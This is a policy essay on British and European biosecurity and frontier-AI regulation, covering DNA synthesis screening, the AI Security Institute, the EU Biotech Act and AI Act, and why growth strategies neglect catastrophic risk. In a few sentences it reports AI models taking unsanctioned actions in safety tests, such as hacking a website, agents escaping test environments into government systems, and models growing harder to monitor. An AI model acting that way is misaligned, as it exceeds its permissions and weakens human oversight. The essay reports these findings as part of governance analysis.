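King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued that the real test of the strategy was whether investment would match ambition. The government has since passed much of that test. Its progress report of July 14, 2026, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), cites more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity laboratories and about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness. By then, the government had also run the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

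Most of this money would help Britain detect or survive an outbreak. Spending to stop people from making a weapon is harder to find in the report, although the report includes more than £5 million for projects in 52 countries. Under the heading "Prevent", ministers also list a £45 million fund to build up the engineering biology industry. A domestic industry can make vaccines, but calling the fund prevention makes the safety effort look bigger than it is.

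### Screening DNA orders

The vision led to DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. Under the guidance, sellers should first confirm who the customer is and what the order is for, and ask for further evidence such as a publication record. They should then compare every sequence of 50 or more nucleotides with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, the seller should ask the customer to show a legitimate use, and should report any remaining suspicion to the Metropolitan Police. Makers of benchtop synthesis machines should build in similar checks.

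The technical standard was demanding for its time. The United States did not adopt the 50-nucleotide threshold in a final policy for grant holders until November 2026. DSIT also encouraged sellers to check a customer's orders together, in case someone was buying short pieces to join up later. It had no method for detecting a buyer who spread the pieces among several companies, and invited researchers to develop one.

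The guidance applies to everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in Britain, including companies without public money, but it is voluntary. The American policy covers fewer people, but those who break it can lose their grants. Britain's binding law applies to the buyer. Anyone who keeps or uses genetic material from the pathogens listed in a 2001 anti-terrorism act must notify the Home Office first, and can be imprisoned for up to five years for failing to do so. A terrorist will not notify the Home Office, and no British law requires the seller to check.

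In a paper on regulating engineering biology, the UK government said that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase" in biosecurity risk, which gave officials a reason to start with voluntary rules. In the July 2026 report, however, ministers describe "significant biological security risks" from the combination of AI, cheaper synthesis and automated laboratories, and say that the technology is advancing faster than policy and leaving gaps in oversight. They also say biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register, the government's public ranking of dangers. If screening is still voluntary a few years from now, that would be fairly good evidence that the government was underweighting the risk by its own standard.

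Economic arguments favor mandatory screening, though not decisively. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites an analysis for Britain that put the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends heavily on an estimate of how many attacks screening would prevent, and there is little history to base that estimate on. When a member of the House of Lords asked about a cost-benefit study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, the science minister replied that officials had heard a presentation of it and were monitoring uptake of the voluntary guidance, but did not say whether screening should be compulsory (Vallance, 2026, *Genetics*).

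Ministers moved closer to a mandate that summer, saying in the July report that they would decide within 12 months whether to put screening on a statutory footing. They also said they would look at options for a law on AI-enabled biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows", a standard phrase that sets no date. Eight days later, a new government under Andy Burnham announced in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that it would break up DSIT, the department responsible for that part of the strategy.

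The idea of mandatory screening survived the reorganization. In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said ministers were considering amending existing law to make laboratories verify that their customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Mandatory screening was therefore becoming more likely, but it was not yet law. Even under a British law, buyers could still try foreign sellers unless the law covered imports or other countries passed similar ones.

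### From the Safety Institute to the Security Institute

Britain took an early lead in addressing the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2023 it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and noted the difficulty of keeping AI aligned with human intent. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute.

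The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was a promotion strategy written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organize the Bletchley summit. He made 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, and advised the government to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute. The plan therefore left catastrophic risk largely to an existing body that had no legal power over developers.

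A month later, DSIT renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and it created a team on criminal misuse (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The institute said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes this as backing away from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

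This change was a loss for people worried about discrimination by AI systems. The narrower remit may have helped with catastrophic misuse, because staff who no longer study biased software can spend more time on weapons risks. Work on alignment risk could have suffered, since that risk involves no criminal or foreign enemy. Comparing the institute's budget and staff before and after the change would be better evidence of its priorities than its name, but the £100 million from 2023 is only a starting point for that comparison.

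The institute's published work suggests that it kept working on alignment. Its first Frontier Trends Report, released in December 2025, covered AI's abilities in biology among other subjects. In August 2026, according to The Star, the institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, such as hacking a website. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that frontier models are getting harder for people to oversee.

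When Burnham broke up DSIT, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the center of government also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, who can act on a warning faster than a junior department could, but it did not separate testing from promotion. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that the Cabinet Office also shares control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies such as Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. If the institute found that a model from one of these companies could help someone design a toxin, the institute's parent department would have a financial interest in how that finding was handled.

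### The frontier AI bill

The institute tests models before release only with developers' consent. The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek legislation to place requirements on companies building the most powerful models. Kraus noted a year later that ministers kept delaying the bill, though they had published the Action Plan.

Britain still did not have the promised law in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group, published its findings on AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. Others concern safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, the power to stop a system, and controls on models that developers use internally. The gap in internal controls matters for alignment risk because a system could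 cause harm inside the company that built it before its public release.

In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the plans included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough. The pledges were a sign that the subject had regained political attention, but a plan to change the law does not itself give the institute any access.

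### The retreat from safety language

Kraus argues that Britain's delays are part of a wider retreat by liberal democracies. The strongest evidence is in their joint statements. In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that included testing models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits as an "AI Action Summit". Much of the attention there was on investment, and the American vice president criticized "hand-wringing about safety". That June, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". They worried mainly about pressure on electricity grids and some people missing out on the technology.

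Counting how often a word appears is weak evidence here, as it is in the surveys of national strategies, because the earlier texts covered catastrophe more but did not require any company to prevent one. In Paris, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement. One of the government's stated objections was that the text did not deal adequately with national security, so the refusal is not clear evidence that Britain rejected safety.

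Whether the 2025 statement looks like a retreat also depends on the year it is compared with. Kraus's own history of the G7 shows that leaders wrote about AI mostly with enthusiasm from 2016 to 2018 and became much more cautious after the release of ChatGPT, so the statement looks like a retreat from 2023 but a return to the earlier habit. Either way, governments gave up a shared warning, which officials can cite when a developer resists and which makes it easier for countries to act together in an emergency.

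States' actions have been more mixed. Kraus acknowledges exceptions, including a first AI dialogue between Britain and China and an international scientific report on AI safety that Britain supports, but considers them increasingly rare. Events since that article appeared in August 2025 have weakened its case. The United States forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026, and Britain's institute continued to publish unwelcome findings about leading developers. The claim of a retreat holds for summit language and work on bias, and Britain's missing bill also supports it, but it does not hold for the testing of dangerous abilities, which both governments have continued.

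### Growth through trust

Supporters of the British approach reply that adoption and security can advance together. The Commons committee argues in its report that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and businesses use it widely, which they will not do if they distrust it. Recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. Safety rules would therefore help growth. The 2023 *National Vision for Engineering Biology* makes much the same argument.

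The argument works best for harms that customers notice. A hospital that reads about an AI agent breaking into computer systems may postpone buying one, so the developer loses money until it fixes the problem. Customers have much less reason to care whether a model would help a stranger design a pathogen, because it can still work perfectly for them. A developer could therefore earn the public's trust with a reliable product while doing little about the rarest and worst dangers, so protection against those has to come from a government that wants it for its own sake.

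Khlaaf and West (2025) raise a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a study of military AI in the United States. They argue that talk of an arms race leads governments to accept lower safety standards for AI than for other critical systems. Nuclear engineers had to ask how much risk the public would tolerate, and then show that a reactor stayed below that level. Governments have not set such a limit for AI, so developers and safety organizations choose their own. Khlaaf and West are also skeptical of warnings about human extinction, which they think distract from proven engineering methods, so they would not necessarily endorse the institute's priorities.

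Their criticism shows that the British reply needs an agreed limit on risk. Without one, ministers can say that adoption and security are both advancing, whatever the tests find. The first of the committee's ten gaps is the need to define the harms and the acceptable level of risk. The criticism does not prove that growth and security conflict, and British civilian policy differs from American military procurement.

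## The European Union's biotechnology and AI laws

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law to make European biotechnology more competitive. It would also require companies that sell dangerous synthetic DNA to check their buyers, and would let governments fine those that don't. A 2024 AI law already requires developers of the most capable models to identify and reduce large-scale risks. These two laws are the best evidence against the claim that growth policy always ignores risk. But the biotechnology law was still a draft in September 2026, and legislators had postponed parts of the AI law that summer to help European companies.

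### What the Biotech Act would do for industry

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) says that European companies struggle to turn excellent science into products. From 2015 to mid-2025, investors put about €25 billion of venture capital into health biotechnology in the EU and about €219 billion in the United States. Of the 67 European biotechnology companies that went public over six years, 66 listed outside the EU. Drug trials involving several European countries take an average of 113 days to approve, while most competing regions decide within 60.

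The Commission wants governments to give "strategic projects" in health biotechnology faster permits and help finding money. It would also work with the European Investment Bank to attract private investors. Makers of some new medicines would get an extra year of protection from competitors, and regulators would approve drug trials faster. The Commission would relax one biosafety rule by exempting trials of certain gene therapies from environmental risk assessment. It argues that the risk is negligible, partly because many of the modified viruses used in these therapies cannot reproduce.

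### Checks on buyers

The chapter on misuse covers a short list of "biotechnology products of concern", including certain genetic sequences and the benchtop machines that can make them. Only people with a "legitimate need" could obtain these products. The Commission could update the list without a new law. Most of the act deals with health, but this chapter would apply to any buyer in the EU and to products sent abroad.

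If a laboratory ordered part of a dangerous virus, the seller would have to ask for proof of identity, evidence that the institution is genuine, and the sequence's intended use. It would then judge whether the need was real, based on factors such as the buyer's publications and safety arrangements. A check from the past five years would be enough if the new order resembled earlier ones. The seller would keep a record of each sale for three years. If something looked wrong, such as a delivery to a home address or a request for a false label, the seller would have to refuse the order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point linked to law enforcement. A university that supplied another institution would have the same duties.

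Benchtop machines would need built-in screening for dangerous sequences. Manufacturers could not store the list of those sequences in a form users could extract, since the list might help an attacker.

Each country would appoint inspectors who could visit companies and make test purchases, and each government would decide how much to spend on inspectors. Governments could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. Each government would set its own penalties within that limit, so a seller might face a heavy fine in one country and a light one in another. The committee of national representatives that coordinates enforcement would also help to promote strategic projects, which creates a mild conflict between its roles as regulator and promoter.

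Unlike the American policy of November 2026, these rules would cover private companies that receive no public funding. But they would not require anyone to compare ordinary orders across sellers, so a buyer could still order the pieces of a virus from several companies. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises EU legislators on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, recommends a stricter system that would license the people who may receive products of concern, as governments do with chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Sellers would then no longer have to judge an unfamiliar buyer's motives, though honest laboratories would have more paperwork.

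The proposal does much less about research. The drafters acknowledge in the preamble that dual-use research of concern needs a "proportionate and risk-based framework", but the chapter does not require anyone to review an experiment before it starts. A team repeating the Australian mousepox work might have to justify buying a sequence but would not have to justify the experiment itself.

The Commission would also appoint up to 25 independent experts to watch for biological risks, including AI models that could help someone design a pathogen. They would also cover specialized biology models that the EU's AI law does not, and that the American government's test of hacking ability could also miss. If at least half of the experts considered such a model dangerous, they could issue a formal alert, and the Commission and national governments would have to take "appropriate measures". The draft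 does not specify those measures or create a new power to make a developer change or withdraw a model.

### How security entered a competitiveness law

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries but let the EU replace conflicting national rules that obstruct trade between those countries. The European Commission relies partly on that power for the safeguards. It argues that some countries have different screening rules and others have none, so careful sellers bear costs that their competitors avoid. A common rule would remove this disadvantage, and the Commission reports that companies asked for one. In its public summary, the Commission says the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse and to "set a level playing field".

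Large American synthesis companies have asked Congress for regulation for much the same reason. But a company has little to gain from asking for rules that would make it give up a profitable product.

Political timing also helped biosecurity. The European Commission (2026) explained that it had split its biotechnology plans into two laws because action on health was urgent, and had included biosecurity measures in the first. The drafters also cited urgency when they skipped the usual impact assessment. The staff analysis, the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), is dated May 26, more than five months after the proposal, so legislators began work without the Commission's full account of what the checks would cost or how much harm they might prevent.

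The Commission's life sciences strategy of January 2002 was a weaker instrument, a policy paper that could not have required anyone to check their customers. It came out a few months after the anthrax letters in the United States, but Europeans were then arguing mainly about genetically modified food, and much of the strategy's 30-point plan concerned investment, skills, ethics and public trust.

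The Biotech Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote. On June 16, 2026, health ministers agreed on a position on a companion law about modified microbes and organs but held only a first debate on the main act, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Council's briefing for that debate, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), presented the act as a way to boost competitiveness. Ministers disagreed about an extra year of protection for medicines, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). In July, national officials set aside two days for the rules on clinical trials, according to a Council agenda (2026). The Austrian Parliament lists another Council paper on the act from September 17.

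The public health and industry committees lead the work in the European Parliament, according to EU Reporter. Members have proposed hundreds of changes, and one volume of them, the European Parliament's *Amendments 603*, runs to number 857. Most of the reported disagreement is about medicines rather than misuse, which may mean that legislators broadly accept the checks or that few have examined them closely. The checks cannot take effect until governments and Parliament settle their disputes about drug companies.

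### The AI Act's duties on the largest models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law sorted AI systems by the risks of their use. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The strictest duties in the final law of 2024 apply to models with "systemic risk", those so capable that they could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations poses this risk.

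The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also cover open-weight models. They have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable powers, and the American government had to use export controls when it wanted two models withdrawn. But the Commission also gave the AI Office the job of building up European AI capabilities,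 which conflicts with its job of helping to enforce the law.

A code of practice drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

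The safety chapter names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must assess whether their model would make biological weapons much easier to design, obtain or use, or make a biological attack much worse. For loss of control, the signs to consider include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

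Before testing a model, the developer must define levels of risk and decide which ones it would accept. It then evaluates the model, in most cases with help from independent evaluators, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. If the risk remains unacceptable, the developer should not release the model. It must report the results to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

No other government examined here has attached such specific duties to alignment risk. China's technical frameworks include warnings about loss of control but are voluntary, and the American AI Action Plan does not mention this risk. The European system still has two serious weaknesses. First, developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, a practice Khlaaf and West criticize, although the AI Office can challenge those limits. Second, the law applies mainly to models that companies put on the European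 market, so a developer could use a more advanced model only for its own research without clearly falling under these duties. The Commons committee found much the same gap in Britain.

### The growth plan and the simplification package

In April 2025 the Commission published a promotion strategy, the AI Continent Action Plan. The Commission wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The plan also covered data, skills and the use of AI by industry. The Commission promised a service desk to help companies comply with the AI Act, which already contained the rules on dangerous models. As with the American bioeconomy plan of 2012, a researcher who read only the plan would therefore underestimate how much the EU was doing about catastrophic risk.

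The Commission also presents the AI Act as good for growth. Its web page on the law, *AI Act*, describes the law as addressing AI's risks and says it "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Many companies disagreed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the EU's rules on AI, privacy and data. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

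Parliament approved the AI amendments in mid-June 2026, and the Council did so by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Original start | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
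| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Not postponed |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Not postponed |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people | None | Added |

The amendments mostly delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that these systems will still need risk management, data controls and human oversight from the new deadline. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from an academic research project, adds that smaller organizations got simpler obligations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its announcement of the vote, says the amendments keep the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little of substance changed but considers this a failure because she thinks the law demands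 too much of high-risk systems.

The postponed rules deal mainly with harm to individuals, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by faulty software. The duties concerning biological weapons and loss of control over AI stayed in force. Pressure for growth therefore does not always lead legislators to set aside the most remote dangers first.

### Would the European approach work elsewhere?

The EU shows that one government can promote a technology and also impose detailed duties to address its worst dangers. For biotechnology, the Commission put both in the same proposal. For AI, the two were separate, but the EU passed the law before the growth plan and kept it afterward. The duties require sellers to know their customers and developers to test their models. These are ordinary tasks for a business, and officials could require them without predicting exactly how a catastrophe would happen.

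Skeptics can reply that strict rules on frontier AI do little harm to Europe's economy, because most of the companies that must follow them are American. The negotiations over the rules support this. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI and proposed that developers regulate themselves. France and Germany had domestic developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three governments lost most of that argument, but their position showed how a country with more such companies might behave. The same explanation fits the EU's choice in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of European businesses, and not the systemic-risk rules, which affect only a few developers.

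This reply is weaker for biotechnology. According to the Commission, that industry contributed €38.1 billion to the EU's economy in 2022 and supported about 913,000 jobs, so Europe has a large industry to protect. However, the proposed checks would affect only a small part of it. Authorized medicines would be exempt from the buyer checks, and the rules would affect most companies only when they ordered a listed sequence or machine. The Commission has shown that a growth law can include inexpensive safeguards, but it has not asked a large European industry to accept an expensive one.

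Another objection is that the rules may not last. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties about seven months after the Commission proposed the delay. The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed a month after it proposed the delay, was still under discussion that autumn. Legislators acted faster on the AI amendments partly because they had to pass them before the original deadline of August 2, 2026. Even so, companies have learned that the EU can move a deadline, and developers could ask for the same relief from the systemic-risk duties.

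European law is harder to undo than an American executive order, because changing the AI Act takes a vote in Parliament and the agreement of most national governments. But the Commission can weaken the law without changing it, by rarely using its enforcement powers. The decision to use them would be hardest if a European developer such as Mistral built a leading model and the AI Office's tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

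## Why promotion strategies leave catastrophic risk out

China passed a law on biological risk before its planners wrote a growth strategy for biotechnology, and the European Commission included checks on DNA buyers in a growth law. Indian officials wrote three growth plans for biotechnology without a comparable safeguard against misuse. Six explanations could account for such differences. More than one may apply to the same government, but they call for different remedies. For example, splitting an agency in two would not address a risk that drafters left out because another ministry already handles it.

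### One body with two jobs

The best-documented conflict between promoting and regulating a technology is that of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946. A 1954 law gave it the jobs of making nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants, and protecting the public from those plants. In the official history *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, Walker (2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

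In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The commission refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it approved construction by three votes to one, though the utilities still had to settle the safety questions before they could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, conceded that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit at that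 stage, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Walker credits the commissioners' staff with basing rules on the best science of the time, and does not think the commissioners were careless about safety. But Congress was demanding reactors, and everyone could see whether they were built, while safety was a matter of judgment. Even without bribery, officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems later than to assume that companies would build the plants.

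The commission later diverted money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder program. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped without reaching the simulated core. The test equipment differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the results did not prove that the cooling systems would fail. But the commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and this secrecy gave its critics a stronger case than the results did.

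By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. Congress abolished the old commission that October, declaring it "in the public interest" to separate licensing from the commission's other work (the law's text is in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over most of the rest. The split was not secure at first. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the regulator and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

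The separate regulator still missed some dangers. In 1979, four years after the regulator opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The regulator put much more emphasis on operator training and on small equipment failures that could lead to severe accidents only after this happened. A separate agency would also have faced much of the same political pressure in 1956, because the members of Congress who attacked the Detroit permit were also demanding faster construction. Their staff considered a split then and advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for a purely regulatory body. A country with few virologists would have the same difficulty today.

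In biotechnology, the same body often promotes research and oversees its risks. India's Department of Biotechnology houses the committee that reviews high-risk experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health controlled the agenda when its advisers reconsidered bird flu studies it had funded. Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) write in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was setting up an institute to both plan the field's growth and establish its safety and security norms.

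The conflict between promoting and regulating an industry doesn't explain other cases well. The US Commerce Department promotes AI exports, yet it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The European Commission promotes biotechnology but proposed heavy fines for careless sellers of dangerous DNA. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has no industry to promote, but its reviews of genetic modification are mainly about accidents. The conflict therefore better explains why regulators apply a rule leniently than why a government never wrote one.

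### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, because in a large group everyone can leave the work to someone else. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to government agencies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a rule would cost a few companies a great deal and help millions of people slightly, the companies usually prevail unless a campaigner or politician rouses the public, often after a scandal or disaster.

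Catastrophic risk is an extreme case of this. Nearly everyone could be a victim, but nobody knows whether they will be, and some of the victims may not have been born yet. A biotechnology company, by contrast, can calculate what a six-month delay would cost it. Trump and colleagues see the same problem inside laboratories and companies, which treat security as an expense because they pay for it while others get most of the benefit.

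People from industry helped write some plans. A Shell employee chaired the panel that wrote Britain's 2012 roadmap for synthetic biology, and half the lead contributors to India's 2026 roadmap worked in the industry. But their involvement does not show what they influenced. The British panel discussed misuse more fully than the American officials who wrote a plan in 2012 without an industry chair.

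Large American DNA suppliers have asked Congress to regulate them, and many suppliers already screen orders at their own expense. Trump and colleagues compare them to the chemical industry, which lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons and helped delay American ratification for 50 years, but now supports chemical arms control. Companies in both industries came to think that a public scandal would cost them more than precautions.

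Olson's theory can accommodate this, because the large DNA suppliers are a small group with much to gain from a law that binds cheaper competitors. If that is why screening has advanced, safeguards that no organized group wants should advance less. American policy fits this prediction so far. Two bills in Congress would bind private DNA sellers, but the government has only promised to study its options for dealing with dangerous experiments in private laboratories.

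The European Union's AI amendments fit this explanation less well. The few developers of the most capable models should have organized more easily than the thousands of businesses that won a delay, yet the developers' duties stayed in force. Most of those developers are American, so legislators may care less about a group's size than about whether its members employ people and pay taxes in the legislators' own countries.

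### What voters reward

Politicians may also neglect prevention because it wins no votes. The main evidence comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They counted spending in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or floods every spring would not distort the result.

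When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. The government also favored relief, spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on it and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

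Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is a little over $7 saved for each dollar spent, or about $15 counting later years. These are averages, and the next project may save less if the government has already paid for the best ones.

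They also tested why voters behaved this way. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones, so benefits arriving under a later president did not fully explain the pattern. The kind of spending mattered more, as voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This is a problem for biosecurity, because individuals receive no payment when a laboratory rejects a dangerous experiment.

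Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When asked which the government should prioritize, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most people who distrusted the government also favored prevention, and respondents still preferred it after reading arguments for relief. Survey respondents often endorse policies that sound sensible, and this was not a random sample. But ballot measures on disaster prevention, which can cost voters money, passed as often as other measures.

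Both findings can be true, because voters may value prevention but seldom hear about it, whereas relief after a hurricane gets heavy news coverage. A ballot measure solves this by putting the proposal in front of them. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Ministers may be leaving prevention out of their plans because they have misjudged the public in the same way.

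A recent catastrophe changes officials' incentives. After COVID-19, Britain committed about £1 billion to pandemic preparedness, and the director of the NIH presented the 2026 ban on dangerous research as a promise kept to the public. Officials evidently expected credit for both. Votes cannot explain why China's planners also wrote far more about responding to epidemics than about preventing misuse, because China has no competitive national elections. Weak political reward is also a better explanation for small budgets than for strategies that don't mention misuse, since adding a paragraph about it requires almost no spending.

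### Competition between states

Governments may also hold back on safeguards because they fear falling behind a rival. According to Walker, the United States did not urgently need nuclear electricity in the early 1950s, but its leaders worried that the Soviet Union, or even Britain, would develop it first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that could draw energy-hungry countries toward Moscow. The commission was under pressure to approve reactors quickly partly because of this race, so competition and the commission's conflicting jobs reinforced each other.

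But a race does not have to lower standards. Khlaaf and West point out that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed formal limits on nuclear risk during the Cold War. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. In 2025, the American biotechnology commission warned that the country had three years to respond to China, but in the same report it asked for licensing of the most dangerous laboratories.

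The effect of rivalry is clearest on safeguards that mostly benefit other countries. Suppose a safeguard costs the country that adopts it $1 billion a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. On average it saves the world $10 billion a year, ten times its cost, but the government paying for it counts only the losses its own people would suffer.

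| Country's share of the global loss | Its average gain per year | Cost per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Declines |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | Accepts |

If the world consisted of twenty countries that each bore 5% of the loss, every one of them would decline to pay the whole bill alone. Yet each would be much better off if they agreed to split the bill and paid $50 million each.

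Competition can also change the large country's decision. If the safeguard sent $2 billion of business a year to a rival, its full cost would be $3 billion, and the country bearing 25% of the loss would decline. It would also decline if attackers could get around the safeguard by buying DNA abroad. A safeguard that removed only a third of the risk would be worth about $0.8 billion a year to the large country, less than it costs. Trump and colleagues describe the resulting unfairness between neighbors. Countries that tolerate risk profit from a new technology, while cautious ones share the danger but not the profits.

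The example implies that large states will do more than small ones. A country's share of world output is a rough guide to how much of the loss it would bear. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, China and the European Union about a sixth each, and India and Britain less than 5% each.

Some evidence fits the idea that large countries have more reason to adopt safeguards because they would bear more of a global loss. China and the European Union have adopted or proposed some of the strictest rules, and in 2021 the Global Health Security Index found no national oversight of dual-use research in 94% of countries, most of them small. The European Union also lets small countries act like a large one. Ireland would bear a tiny share of a global loss and might decline an expensive safeguard by itself, but an EU law would require all 27 members to adopt it.

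By this reasoning, the United States should do the most, but its rules for dangerous research mainly bind institutions that take federal money. Indian and British safety laws cover private laboratories too, possibly because they deal with accidents, many of which hurt people near the laboratory first. Even a small country bears most of the loss from such accidents, so it has reason to act alone.

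Britain is an exception for a different reason. It produces little more than 3% of world output, but its government was among the first to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In the example, a country with a 3% share would gain $0.3 billion a year, enough to justify a safeguard on the scale of Britain's original £100 million taskforce. A country's size should matter mainly for expensive safeguards, and most of the safeguards governments have adopted so far are cheap, so the prediction has not had a hard test.

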